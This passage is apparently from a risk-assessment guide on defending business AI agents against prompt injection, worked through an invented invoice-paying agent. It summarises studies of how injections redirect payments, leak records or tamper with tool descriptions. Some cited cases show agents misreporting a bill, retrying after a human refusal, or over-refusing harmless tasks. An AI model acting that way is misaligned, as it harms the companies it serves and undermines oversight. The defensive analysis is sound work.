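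Structural controls are also easier to evaluate in advance. A company knows what a $5,000 payment cap will do against an attack nobody has invented yet, but not what a filter will do. The same Anthropic filters stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against one model, and less than a fifth against another.

Filters can still help when structural limits are in place, because an attacker can do anything those limits allow. If the payment cap is $5,000, a filter may be all that prevents a fraudulent payment of $4,000. However, Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, comments on a Google framework that combines both kinds of control and doubts that safeguards without guarantees are worth adding.

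### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Narrowing permissions is usually the easiest control to adopt, because the company can start by removing those the task never uses. The invoice agent only needs to read payment records, so taking away its ability to edit them doesn't affect its work. Narrowing the permissions it does use takes more work. For example, a programmer could replace its access to all payment records with a tool that returns one supplier's record at a time. Google's framework suggests changing an agent's permissions to suit each request, but Willison points out that this would probably require another AI model, which an injection could also influence.

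Short-lived credentials stop working after minutes or hours, so a thief has less time to use a stolen one. The credential that Cline failed to delete still worked eight days after the company removed its vulnerable agent, but one that lasted an hour would have been useless by then. But expiry doesn't help against an injection that acts during the session, because the agent's credential is still valid. Expiry can also interrupt long tasks.

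Restricting outgoing connections limits the agent to approved addresses. This stopped every leak in the small comparison by Lan and colleagues, but it fails if an approved service passes data on to others, as happened with EchoLeak. The agent also cannot consult a new website until someone approves it.

An isolated environment, or sandbox, lets the agent run code without access to the company's other files and logins. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability. Isolation also protects other systems only to the extent that they are separate from the agent's environment, as the shared cache in the Cline case showed.

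Spending caps can have several levels. Google's framework gives the example of a policy that blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total, because an attacker can make the agent send many small payments. If the company also sets a daily cap, the most it can lose is that cap multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. At $20,000 a day, a theft that continues for 60 working days could cost $1.2 million, so the company also needs to review payments regularly.

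Delays and reversible actions give the company time to correct a mistake. Software can hold payments until the next afternoon, or move emails to a recovery folder when the agent deletes them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) matches safeguards to how reversible the harm is, and classes failures in managing financial accounts as significant but recoverable. That is true while the company still holds the payment, but often false once a thief has the money. A delay helps only if someone checks the payments during it, and it can't undo a leak that has already happened. It can also cost the company early-payment discounts.

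### Matching the agent's privileges to the author's

David C credits Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista with the rule that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote what it is reading. To apply it, the company asks what that person could do without the agent. A supplier can submit an invoice and ask about its own payments. An agent reading the supplier's email could therefore add the invoice to a queue, look up that supplier's record and reply, but could not see other suppliers' records or release a payment. An injection would gain its author very little, because they could have got the same result by asking.

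When the agent's context contains text from several people, the natural extension is to keep only the permissions they all share:

$$P_{\text{agent}} = \bigcap_{a} P_a$$

Here *P<sub>a</sub>* is the set of things that author *a* may do. If the invoice agent reads 50 suppliers' emails in one session, it keeps hardly any permissions, because no supplier may see another's records. Starting a new session for each email avoids this, as long as the agent carries no notes between sessions.

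The rule depends on software identifying who wrote each piece of text, which is difficult with forwarded emails and shared documents. An attacker who takes over a supplier's mailbox also gets that supplier's privileges.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from a similar principle, that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they propose six designs for agents with narrower jobs.

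| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see their results | Influence the choice, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading outside content | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Produce a wrong answer about its own document |
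| Dual LLM | One model plans and has the tools, while another reads outside content without any tools | Corrupt the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Corrupt the values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step that used the request |

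Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A model checks each file separately and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file wrongly counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by submitting a false invoice.

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, combines the dual-LLM design with checks on where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. Suppose an employee asks it to pay the invoice in a supplier's latest email. The planning model sees only this request and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the payment details and call the payment tool. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the details. The software that runs the program labels every value with its source and who may read it, and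 checks those labels against the company's policies before each tool call. A policy might require account numbers to come from the company's own records. An injection in the email could then change the amount, but it could not add a step or redirect the money.

The checks on data matter because an attacker may not need to change the plan. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 40.7% against one with a fixed plan. CaMeL's two-model design reduced the rate to 25.0%. Adding its ordinary data tracking reduced it only to 23.1%, because the software lost the tracking labels when the second model extracted a value. A stricter version, which also tracked indirect influence, stopped every attack. A buyer should ask which version a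 product uses and who wrote its policies, since complete policies are much harder to write for a real workplace than for a test.

### What a fixed plan costs

The original evaluation of CaMeL found a fairly modest loss of usefulness, but two studies from 2026 report larger losses. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) evaluates CaMeL in teams of agents that answer questions about industrial equipment. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

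In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested smaller or cheaper models on banking, messaging and travel tasks. CaMeL lowered task completion by 25 to 51 percentage points. With Claude Haiku 4.5, completion fell from 70% to 40%. With CaMeL in place, an adaptive attacker succeeded at most 1.8% of the time against any model. The two studies used different tasks, but they suggest that stronger models cope better with a fixed plan. A company using a newer model should measure the drop in completion on its own tasks.

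Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures came from having to plan before seeing any results. If a lookup shows that another step is needed, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can only follow paths already in its program. It may also carry on with the wrong data when a tool returns something close to what the program requested. CaMeL should therefore cause fewer failures on tasks with predictable steps, such as matching an invoice to an order, than on open-ended ones.

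Ma and colleagues also tested Progent, which limits the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request. It lowered task completion by at most 7 points with the three main models on the simpler tasks. On a more open-ended set, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 47% to 7%. With ROPE, which tracks where sensitive values came from, the rate was 43%. Several of the researchers who ran these tests also built ROPE, so that result needs independent confirmation.

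Like the Rule of Two, CaMeL can fail when a company applies it to each agent separately. In one attack by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent copied text from a database into its request to a second agent, which treated the text as a trusted instruction. Sending data separately from instructions stopped all such attacks in their benchmark but lowered performance on the equipment tasks by a further 3.2 points.

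### Buying the limits in a product

A company can also buy ready-made structural limits. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT's enterprise, education and healthcare plans in February 2026 and extended it to personal and small-business accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the setting restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off Agent Mode, Deep Research, images in responses and file downloads. On the enterprise plans, administrators can choose which connected apps and which actions within them remain available.

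Lockdown Mode mainly removes one part of the lethal trifecta, the ways to send data out. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes the company as saying that data may still leak through apps left on, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* notes that the setting also leaves memory and Codex's network access unchanged.

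OpenAI says most users don't need the setting. It may suit an executive who wants to discuss confidential documents, but it can't make an autonomous agent safe, because it turns Agent Mode off.

### Filters and their costs

Model makers train their models to give less weight to instructions in outside content. Customers get this without extra work, but a more cautious model may refuse harmless tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues. They suspect the model associated the well-known benchmark with attacks, in which case it would refuse less often in ordinary work.

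Developers can also mark outside text as data. In tests by Ma and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini, marking reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate from 52% to 47%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 67% to 60%. That is a poor trade, although GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model.

David C warns against simple input classifiers that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Trained classifiers have a similar weakness. PIGuard stopped every attack from a fixed set on GPT-4o-mini, but an adaptive attacker succeeded 28% of the time. PIGuard and another trained classifier, ProtectAI, also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that it needed.

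How well PIGuard worked depended on how specific the user's request was. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 17% of cases when the request specified everything, and in 54% when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions the content contained. In an open-ended task, an attack can look like ordinary work, so the classifier has little to detect. Making the request more precise is therefore a control that takes little effort. For example, "Pay the invoices that match an order" leaves less for a stranger to decide than "process whatever came in overnight".

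An action classifier instead checks whether a proposed tool call fits the user's request. Claude Code's auto mode uses one, along with a check on incoming content. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three models in this mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, so the test is weak evidence of what the mode adds. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a harder test using synthetic attacks designed to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

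### Human approval and its failure rate

Human approval can also fail, though companies often treat it as the final safeguard. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers did worse as requests accumulated, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

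Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was promoting auto mode. The testers were also working on someone else's project and had nothing of their own to lose, so an accountant approving real payments should do better. The decline over a session is more worrying because that accountant may also face dozens of requests a day.

Evidence from ordinary use supports this. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Part of the difference may be because most commands are harmless and people often want to change a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make the command's effect clear. Software practitioners interviewed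 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. One had refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach. A refusal should therefore block the outcome and not just one tool call. For example, refusing a payment should block every payment to that account.

Better information helps people judge an agent's requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. An injection makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name. The researchers gave 80 volunteers a mix of harmful and harmless requests, with one of four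 levels of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

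The difference between the last two rows may be chance, but the fall from 55.0% to 24.2% is large. Reviewers still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, even though half of all requests were harmful. Real attacks are much rarer, so people at work will probably be less alert than these reviewers.

People should therefore review only the few actions that are hard to reverse and that the reviewer can check against something outside the agent's control. These include large payments, new payees and changes of bank details, but not most shell commands or long emails that may contain one sensitive line. The approval request should show facts that software took from the company's records, because an injection could influence any explanation the agent writes.

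### When two layers are better than one

Suppliers sometimes argue that an attacker must defeat two layers, so the customer can multiply their failure rates. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, only 1% should get past both. This is correct only if the layers fail independently, meaning that an attack which gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> are the failure rates and *φ* is the correlation between the failures, the share that gets past both is

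$$P = q_1q_2 + \varphi\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}$$

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of seven layers of protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. The layers' misses were positively correlated in all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through 1% if their misses were independent, but between 3.7% and 7.8% with correlations in that range. Almost all of the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty. The layers therefore mostly failed together because some attacks were harder for all of them, and an adaptive attacker will look for those attacks.

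In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and human testers stopped 6 of them. If they had caught these at their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have reduced the number of dangerous commands that got through from 116 to 110. Human review added almost nothing to the classifier in this test, partly because testers caught few dangerous commands overall and partly because they tended to miss the same ones as the classifier.

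Using a different supplier for each layer helps less than it might seem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also cites research finding that different language models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

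Suppliers may also be unable to measure the correlation. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) explains that if one layer blocks nearly every attack, too few get through to show whether another layer would also miss them.

Without such a measurement, a risk owner can still estimate a range for the share of attacks that defeats both layers. It can't exceed the lower of the two failure rates, and if the failures are positively correlated, it can't be less than the product of those rates. For two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, the range is 1% to 10%. A payment cap complements a classifier better than a second classifier does, because persuasive wording has no effect on the cap. The cap and the classifier could still fail together, for example if an administrator accidentally turned both off.

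### The controls compared

| Control | What it limits | How it fails | What usefulness it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | What the agent can read or change | Someone grants too much, or another route exists | Nothing for unused permissions, some flexibility for others |
| Short-lived credentials | How long a stolen login works | The attack happens before expiry | Interruptions to long tasks |
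| Restricted outgoing connections | Where data can go | An approved service passes data on | Access to new sites and services |
| Isolated environment | Spread to other systems | The environment shares a file store or credential | Setup for each new capability |
| Spending caps | Money lost per payment or per day | Theft continues unnoticed below the cap | Large payments need another process |
| Delays and reversible actions | Permanent damage | Nobody checks in time, or the harm is a leak | Speed |
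| Dropping to the author's privileges | What an outsider gains from an injection | Software misidentifies the author | Unsupervised action on outsiders' requests |
| Fixed plan with data tracking | New steps and misuse of outside data | Missing policies or lost labels | 13 to 51 points of task completion in the 2026 tests |
| Training and marking | How often the model follows an injection | A new or adaptive attack | Some refusals and failed tasks |
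| Classifiers | How many attacks reach the model or a tool | An attack that looks like ordinary work | Harmless work blocked, up to half of tasks in one test |
| Human approval | Selected high-risk actions | Habit, haste or missing information | Staff time and delay |

### The invoice agent's controls

The company in the invented example bought its agent as a finished product and can't rebuild it around a fixed plan, but it can limit the systems that the agent uses. It first makes the agent's access to payment records read-only, so the agent can't change the bank details used in the weekly payment run. It also moves password reset messages to a different mailbox and turns off link previews in the accounts team's chat channel.

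The agent now handles each supplier email in a separate session, in which it can look up only the supplier whose address matches the sender's. It can reply only to the address on file, using standard messages. A thief who controls a supplier's mailbox might still obtain that supplier's payment history, but a single email can no longer expose all 900 suppliers. Staff have to answer any question the standard messages don't cover.

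The payment tool accepts only bank accounts already on file. It holds each payment until the next afternoon, pays no more than $20,000 a day without approval, and refers any single payment above $5,000 to an employee for review. The employee sees the order, the supplier's usual amounts and the date its bank details last changed. When a supplier asks to change those details, an employee phones the number on file before editing the record. The call also guards against the kind of polite request to update an account that the agent followed in two test scenarios.

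The company expects about seven large payments and one change of bank details each working day, few enough for an employee to check properly. It also leaves the supplier's injection filters on, mainly to protect smaller payments and replies. The agent still handles most invoices without help, but some payments go out a day later and the accounts team spends about 40 minutes a day on checks.

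## Calculating the risk that remains

Once a company has estimated the harm, the likelihood and the effect of its controls, it can combine them into a yearly figure. The simplest is the expected loss, which is the average cost per year if the same year could happen many times over:

$$E = N \times p \times L$$

Here *N* is the number of hostile messages the agent reads in a year, *p* is the chance that each one succeeds, and *L* is the average loss per success.

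All the inputs for the invoice agent are invented, like the agent itself. The company's records suggested 2 to 20 hostile emails a year. It plans for 50, to allow for growth and for injections that arrive through price lists and suppliers' websites. It sets the chance of success at 1%, slightly above the 0.8% of attempts that succeeded in its own test with the supplier's filters on. It then judges that 60% of successes would be fraudulent payments ($40,000), 35% would be leaks of supplier records ($600,000), and 5% would spread into the finance system ($5 million). In dollars, the average loss per success is

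$$L = 0.60 \times 40{,}000 + 0.35 \times 600{,}000 + 0.05 \times 5{,}000{,}000 = 484{,}000$$

If each of fifty messages a year has a 1% chance of success, the average is 0.5 successes a year and the expected annual loss is $242,000. The chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 39%.

### Why the ruinous loss needs its own figure

The company's expected loss of $242,000 a year is an average of very different outcomes. In about six years out of ten it will lose nothing, and in most of the others it will lose $40,000 or $600,000. It also has a 2.5% chance each year of losing $5 million. A company that loses $20,000 to petty fraud every month has almost the same expected annual loss, but it can budget for the cost.

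The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* distinguishes a company's capacity for loss (how much it can lose and stay solvent) from its tolerance for loss (how much its managers are willing to lose). Suppose the invoice company could survive a loss of $3 million but not $5 million. The 2.5% is then the yearly chance that the agent puts it out of business, and over ten years the chance is about 22%. The expected loss doesn't show this risk, so the finance director needs both figures.

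The rarest outcome, an attack spreading into the finance system, accounts for $250,000 of the $484,000 average loss per successful attack, more than any other outcome, but has the least evidence behind it. If only 2% of successful attacks spread this way and payment fraud made up the difference, the average would fall to about $335,000. At 10%, it would rise to $732,000. The company cannot tell 2% from 10% because only four attacks succeeded in its test.

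### A filter or structural limits

The company considers two ways to reduce the risk. One is an additional filter that cuts an attack's chance of success from 1% to 0.2%. This lowers the expected loss to $48,400 and the chance of at least one successful attack to about 10%.

The other is to rely on its structural limits, mainly the $5,000 cap on unapproved payments, replies only to addresses on file, and no login to the finance system. These don't make the model harder to fool, so the chance of at least one success is still 39%, but they rule out the two larger losses. If every success becomes a payment fraud of $5,000, the expected loss is half of that, $2,500. Staff spend 40 minutes a day on checks, which costs about $9,000 a year at $54 an hour.

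The company then repeats the calculation for an attacker who succeeds 20% of the time whichever filter the company uses. This attacker could be someone who bought the same product and practised on it.

| Configuration | Chance of success per message | Expected yearly loss | Chance of a $5 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional controls | 1% | $242,000 | 2.5% |
| Additional filter | 0.2% | $48,400 | 0.5% |
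| Structural limits | 1% | $2,500, plus $9,000 of staff time | None while the limits hold |
| Stronger attacker, with or without the filter | 20% | $4.84 million | 39% |
| Stronger attacker, structural limits | 20% | $50,000, plus $9,000 of staff time | None while the limits hold |

The filter reduces *p*, which depends partly on the attacker's skill, while the limits reduce *L*, which depends on what the company lets the agent do. So a better attacker can make the filter worthless but can't get more out of a single payment than the cap allows. Adding the filter to the limits would save another $2,000 a year against the ordinary attacker, so it would be worth buying only if it cost less than that, including the cost of blocking harmless invoices. The filter would be worth more if the company doubted that its limits would work.

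These figures are doubtful for several reasons. The $2,500 figure is based on one payment per successful attack, but the agent can pay up to $20,000 a day without approval. If each successful attack took that full amount, the expected loss would be $10,000 with the ordinary attacker and $200,000 with the stronger one. The $2,500 also leaves out the harm from disclosing a supplier's payment history. If a thief controls the supplier's mailbox, the limits still allow the agent to send that history there.

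The protection from the cap also depends on the employee who reviews larger payments. A thief who asks for $40,000 gains more on average than one who asks for $5,000 if the employee approves more than one in eight fraudulent requests. Reviewers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved almost a quarter of harmful requests even with the best information. At that rate, the thief asking for $40,000 would gain nearly $10,000 on average, about double the $5,000 cap.

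Finally, someone may switch the limits off by mistake. If they were off for 1% of the year, less than four days, the expected loss from the stronger attacker would rise from $50,000 to about $98,000. The Open Group recommends labelling a risk "fragile" when it is low only because a single preventive control is working, and "unstable" when it is low only because few people attack. Both labels are useful beside a low loss estimate, which readers may otherwise take as a sign of safety.

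### Ranges in place of single figures

The company doesn't know how many hostile messages it will receive, and the single figure of 50 hides that uncertainty. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method for estimating cyber losses, uses ranges instead. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) divides risk into the same parts as the formula above, under different names. The 50 messages are the "threat event frequency", the 1% is the "susceptibility", and the $484,000 is the "loss magnitude". The model also distinguishes between direct losses from an attack and losses that depend on how other people react. For the invoice company, investigators' fees are a direct loss, while settlements depend on whether suppliers make claims.

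For each part, the Open Group asks for a range that the analyst is 90% sure contains the true value. It suggests testing the range with an imaginary bet. The analyst chooses between winning $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the ranges. A program picks a random value from each range, simulates a year of attacks with those values and adds up the losses. It repeats this thousands of times and reports how often each total occurred.

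Suppose the invoice company is 90% sure that it will receive between 10 and 250 hostile messages, with 50 in the middle, and 90% sure that each has between a 0.2% and a 5% chance of success, with 1% in the middle. It keeps the loss per success at $484,000. It models both ranges with lognormal distributions, which extend much further above the middle value than below it. Multiplying the loss per success by the low ends of both ranges gives an expected loss of about $10,000, and using the high ends gives about $6 million, but both values are rarely that low or that high at once. The 90% range for the expected loss is therefore narrower, from about $25,000 to $2.4 million.

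The average over all the simulated years is about $630,000, or 2.6 times the $242,000 calculated from the middle values. It is higher because the bad years are much further from the middle than the good ones. The chance of a $5 million loss also rises, from 2.5% to nearly 6%. A company that puts its best guesses into the formula and ignores how uncertain they are will tend to underestimate both the average and the chance of a loss that large.

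One weakness of the simulation is that the Open Group treats the factors as independent. Attackers who find a method that works will probably use it more, so the number of messages and their chance of success may rise together. In the extreme case where the two always rise and fall together, the average would be about $1.6 million.

The FAIR Institute notes that the chance of losing more than a given amount can be more useful to report than the average yearly loss. For the invoice agent without the limits, the middle values give about an 18% chance of losing more than $500,000 next year, which a finance director could act on.

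### What a red, amber and green chart leaves out

Many companies instead use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, whose cells are red, amber or green. It is quick and needs no arithmetic. Suppose the invoice company rates an outcome as highly likely if it happens more than once every five years, and moderately likely if it happens once every five to 50 years. It rates a loss below $100,000 as low impact and one above $1 million as high.

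Payment fraud then has high likelihood and low impact, so it is amber. The leak is moderate on both scales, so it is also amber, although its expected loss is $105,000 a year and the fraud's is $12,000. After the company adds its structural limits, the expected loss from fraud falls to $2,500 a year, but the fraud is still amber. Someone who looked only at the chart might conclude that the limits had not reduced payment fraud, and that it now mattered as much as a leak costing 42 times more.

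Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this "range compression". He shows that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also shows that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when frequent events do little damage and rare ones do a lot, as with the invoice agent's three losses.

A risk matrix can rank the smaller of two risks higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox and others about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard would give both leaks the highest frequency rating and rate the larger spill as more severe, so the weekly leak ranks higher. But the frequent leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

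The labels are also ambiguous. The security team at Swisscom, a Swiss telecoms company, complained that nobody could say what "red" or "high" meant, according to ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom*.

Krisper wants companies to stop using matrices, while Cox only urges caution. A reasonable compromise is to calculate the risk first, then assign it a colour on a scale that management has approved. In the Open Group's example scale, an average yearly loss of $100,000 to $999,999 is moderate and one below $10,000 is very low. The company's limits would move the invoice agent from moderate to very low, which describes the change much better than a matrix on which the agent stays amber.

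### When one attack works on every copy

The 39% chance of at least one success assumes that the messages succeed or fail independently. Suppose all 50 are copies of one template, which has a 1% chance of working on this agent and works every time if it works at all. The average is still half a success a year, and the expected loss is still $242,000. But the company now has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of 50 successes, which would cost $24.2 million on average. In practice the company would probably notice and stop the agent before the fiftieth success, which is another reason to spend money on detecting attacks early.

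The same problem affects everyone who uses the product. Suppose *n* companies each face losses with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the correlation between any two companies' losses is *ρ*. The standard deviation of their average loss is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If a thousand companies pool their risk and their losses are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss per company falls to about 3% of *σ*, the standard deviation of a single company's loss. If the losses have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, it falls only to about 32%, and adding a million more companies would barely lower it further.

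Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, develop this idea for banks in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They adapt the formula that banks use for bad loans, calculating expected harm as the probability of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and by how far the harm spreads. They prove that when many agents share an AI model, part of the risk remains however many agents there are. They also conclude that monitoring can't remove the risk of irreversible harm, but they explicitly assume that a review can't intercept the irreversible action. That assumption fits a leaked file better than a payment the bank won't send until the next day. Their numbers are illustrative, and they describe fitting their risk model to real data as the central open problem.

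Using several suppliers may help less than a company hopes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) concludes that using more models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures. The paper studies how language-model agents trade in financial markets, so it is only indirect evidence about injections.

Correlation also makes insurance hard to buy. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. They advise insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those caused by failures at a model provider. Trout's employer underwrites AI risk and so has an interest in this market, but advising insurers to exclude these losses does little to promote its business. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker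 Aon, who said that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but can't easily price a failure that affects many customers at once. The invoice company should therefore not subtract an insurance payment from its $5 million loss until it has read the policy's exclusions.

### Giving an agent a risk budget

A yearly risk estimate doesn't stop an agent from doing anything. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), from Purdue University and the AI company Perplexity, try to make acceptable risk part of the decision about each tool call. They draw on a 2004 proposal by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. Software measures the risk of each action, adds it to a running total, and compares the total with a limit.

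Before a task begins, a language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit constraints, such as an approved recipient, a limit of $200 per transfer or a limit of three emails. It also places the task in a category. For each category, RATION has a list of permitted tools and three thresholds, for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact someone, and the amount of text processed. It sets each threshold at the 95th percentile of earlier harmless runs, so about one ordinary task in 20 will exceed any given threshold.

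Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks any that breaks an explicit constraint or uses a tool outside the list. If a call would exceed a threshold, the software holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises that threshold by 50%.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks, using GPT-5.4 for the first and GPT-4.1 for the others. The table shows the share of attacked runs in which the attacker succeeded and the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked.

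| Test | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, RATION | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

RATION reduces the agent's usefulness only slightly, but on DTap, the hardest test, one attack in six still succeeded. A simple filter on which tools the agent could use let 11.2% of DTap attacks succeed, but the agent completed only 29.0% of its ordinary tasks.

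Most of the protection came from the explicit constraints. On AgentDyn, these alone cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of permitted tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the running totals, which are the most novel part, lowered it to 1.4%. In the telecoms part of DTap, the totals made no difference to security.

With up to 200 runs per task in which to adapt, the best automated attack raised the success rate in the telecoms tasks from 6.4% to 15.7%. All of these successful adaptive attacks tampered with the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION treats as trustworthy. In one, the agent looked up a bill of $75.89 correctly but told the user it was $80. RATION didn't detect the change because it checks tool calls, not answers. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run and let the attackers adapt again, the success rate fell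 to 1.2%.

RATION's main weakness for the invoice company is that its running totals measure activity rather than harm. A fraudulent $40,000 payment counts as one call, just as a $40 payment does. The request "process whatever came in overnight" contains no recipient or amount from which to extract a constraint. A threshold based on past behaviour reflects what is normal, which may be more or less than the company can afford to lose. The company would need to add a running total in dollars, and Du and colleagues suggest adding measures for particular fields. It would also need to turn the soft thresholds into firm limits, because an agent can currently exceed them by insisting. After three interventions, a threshold is more than three times its original level.

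### Scoring whole attack paths

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) covers an earlier stage, when a company is still designing a system and has no tests or logs. It uses attack-defence trees, each with an attacker's goal at the top, such as leaking patients' records. The branches are the steps that lead to that goal, and each control is shown beside the steps it makes harder.

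Each step gets an exploitability score taken from the CVSS score of a similar known flaw. The score depends on whether the attacker can work over a network, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to act. The tree uses the easiest step's score when any one of several steps would be enough, and the hardest step's score when the attacker needs all of them. The method adds the impact only at the top of the tree, to avoid counting the same harm at every step.

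In the researchers' example of a healthcare assistant, the prompt injection path has an exploitability score of 3.89, the highest the formula allows in practice. Making it harder to reach the model's input lowers the score to 1.62, while adding guardrails around the model lowers it only to 2.22. Doing both also gives 1.62, because the score depends on the harder stage. The researchers consider this useful because a company can see when a second control adds little. They also rate each control's cost from 1 to 4, and put human approval at the most expensive level.

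The scores are much less useful as measures of risk. Many of the paths score about 7.5 overall, which Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute partly to their choice of similar, severe scenarios. They say that equal scores don't mean equal risks. The scores also don't combine the way probabilities do. If an attacker has five independent routes that each work 10% of the time, at least one works 41% of the time, but taking the easiest route's score is like reporting 10%. If the attacker needs two independent steps that each work 10% of the time, both work only 1% of the time, but taking the hardest step's score is also like reporting 10%.

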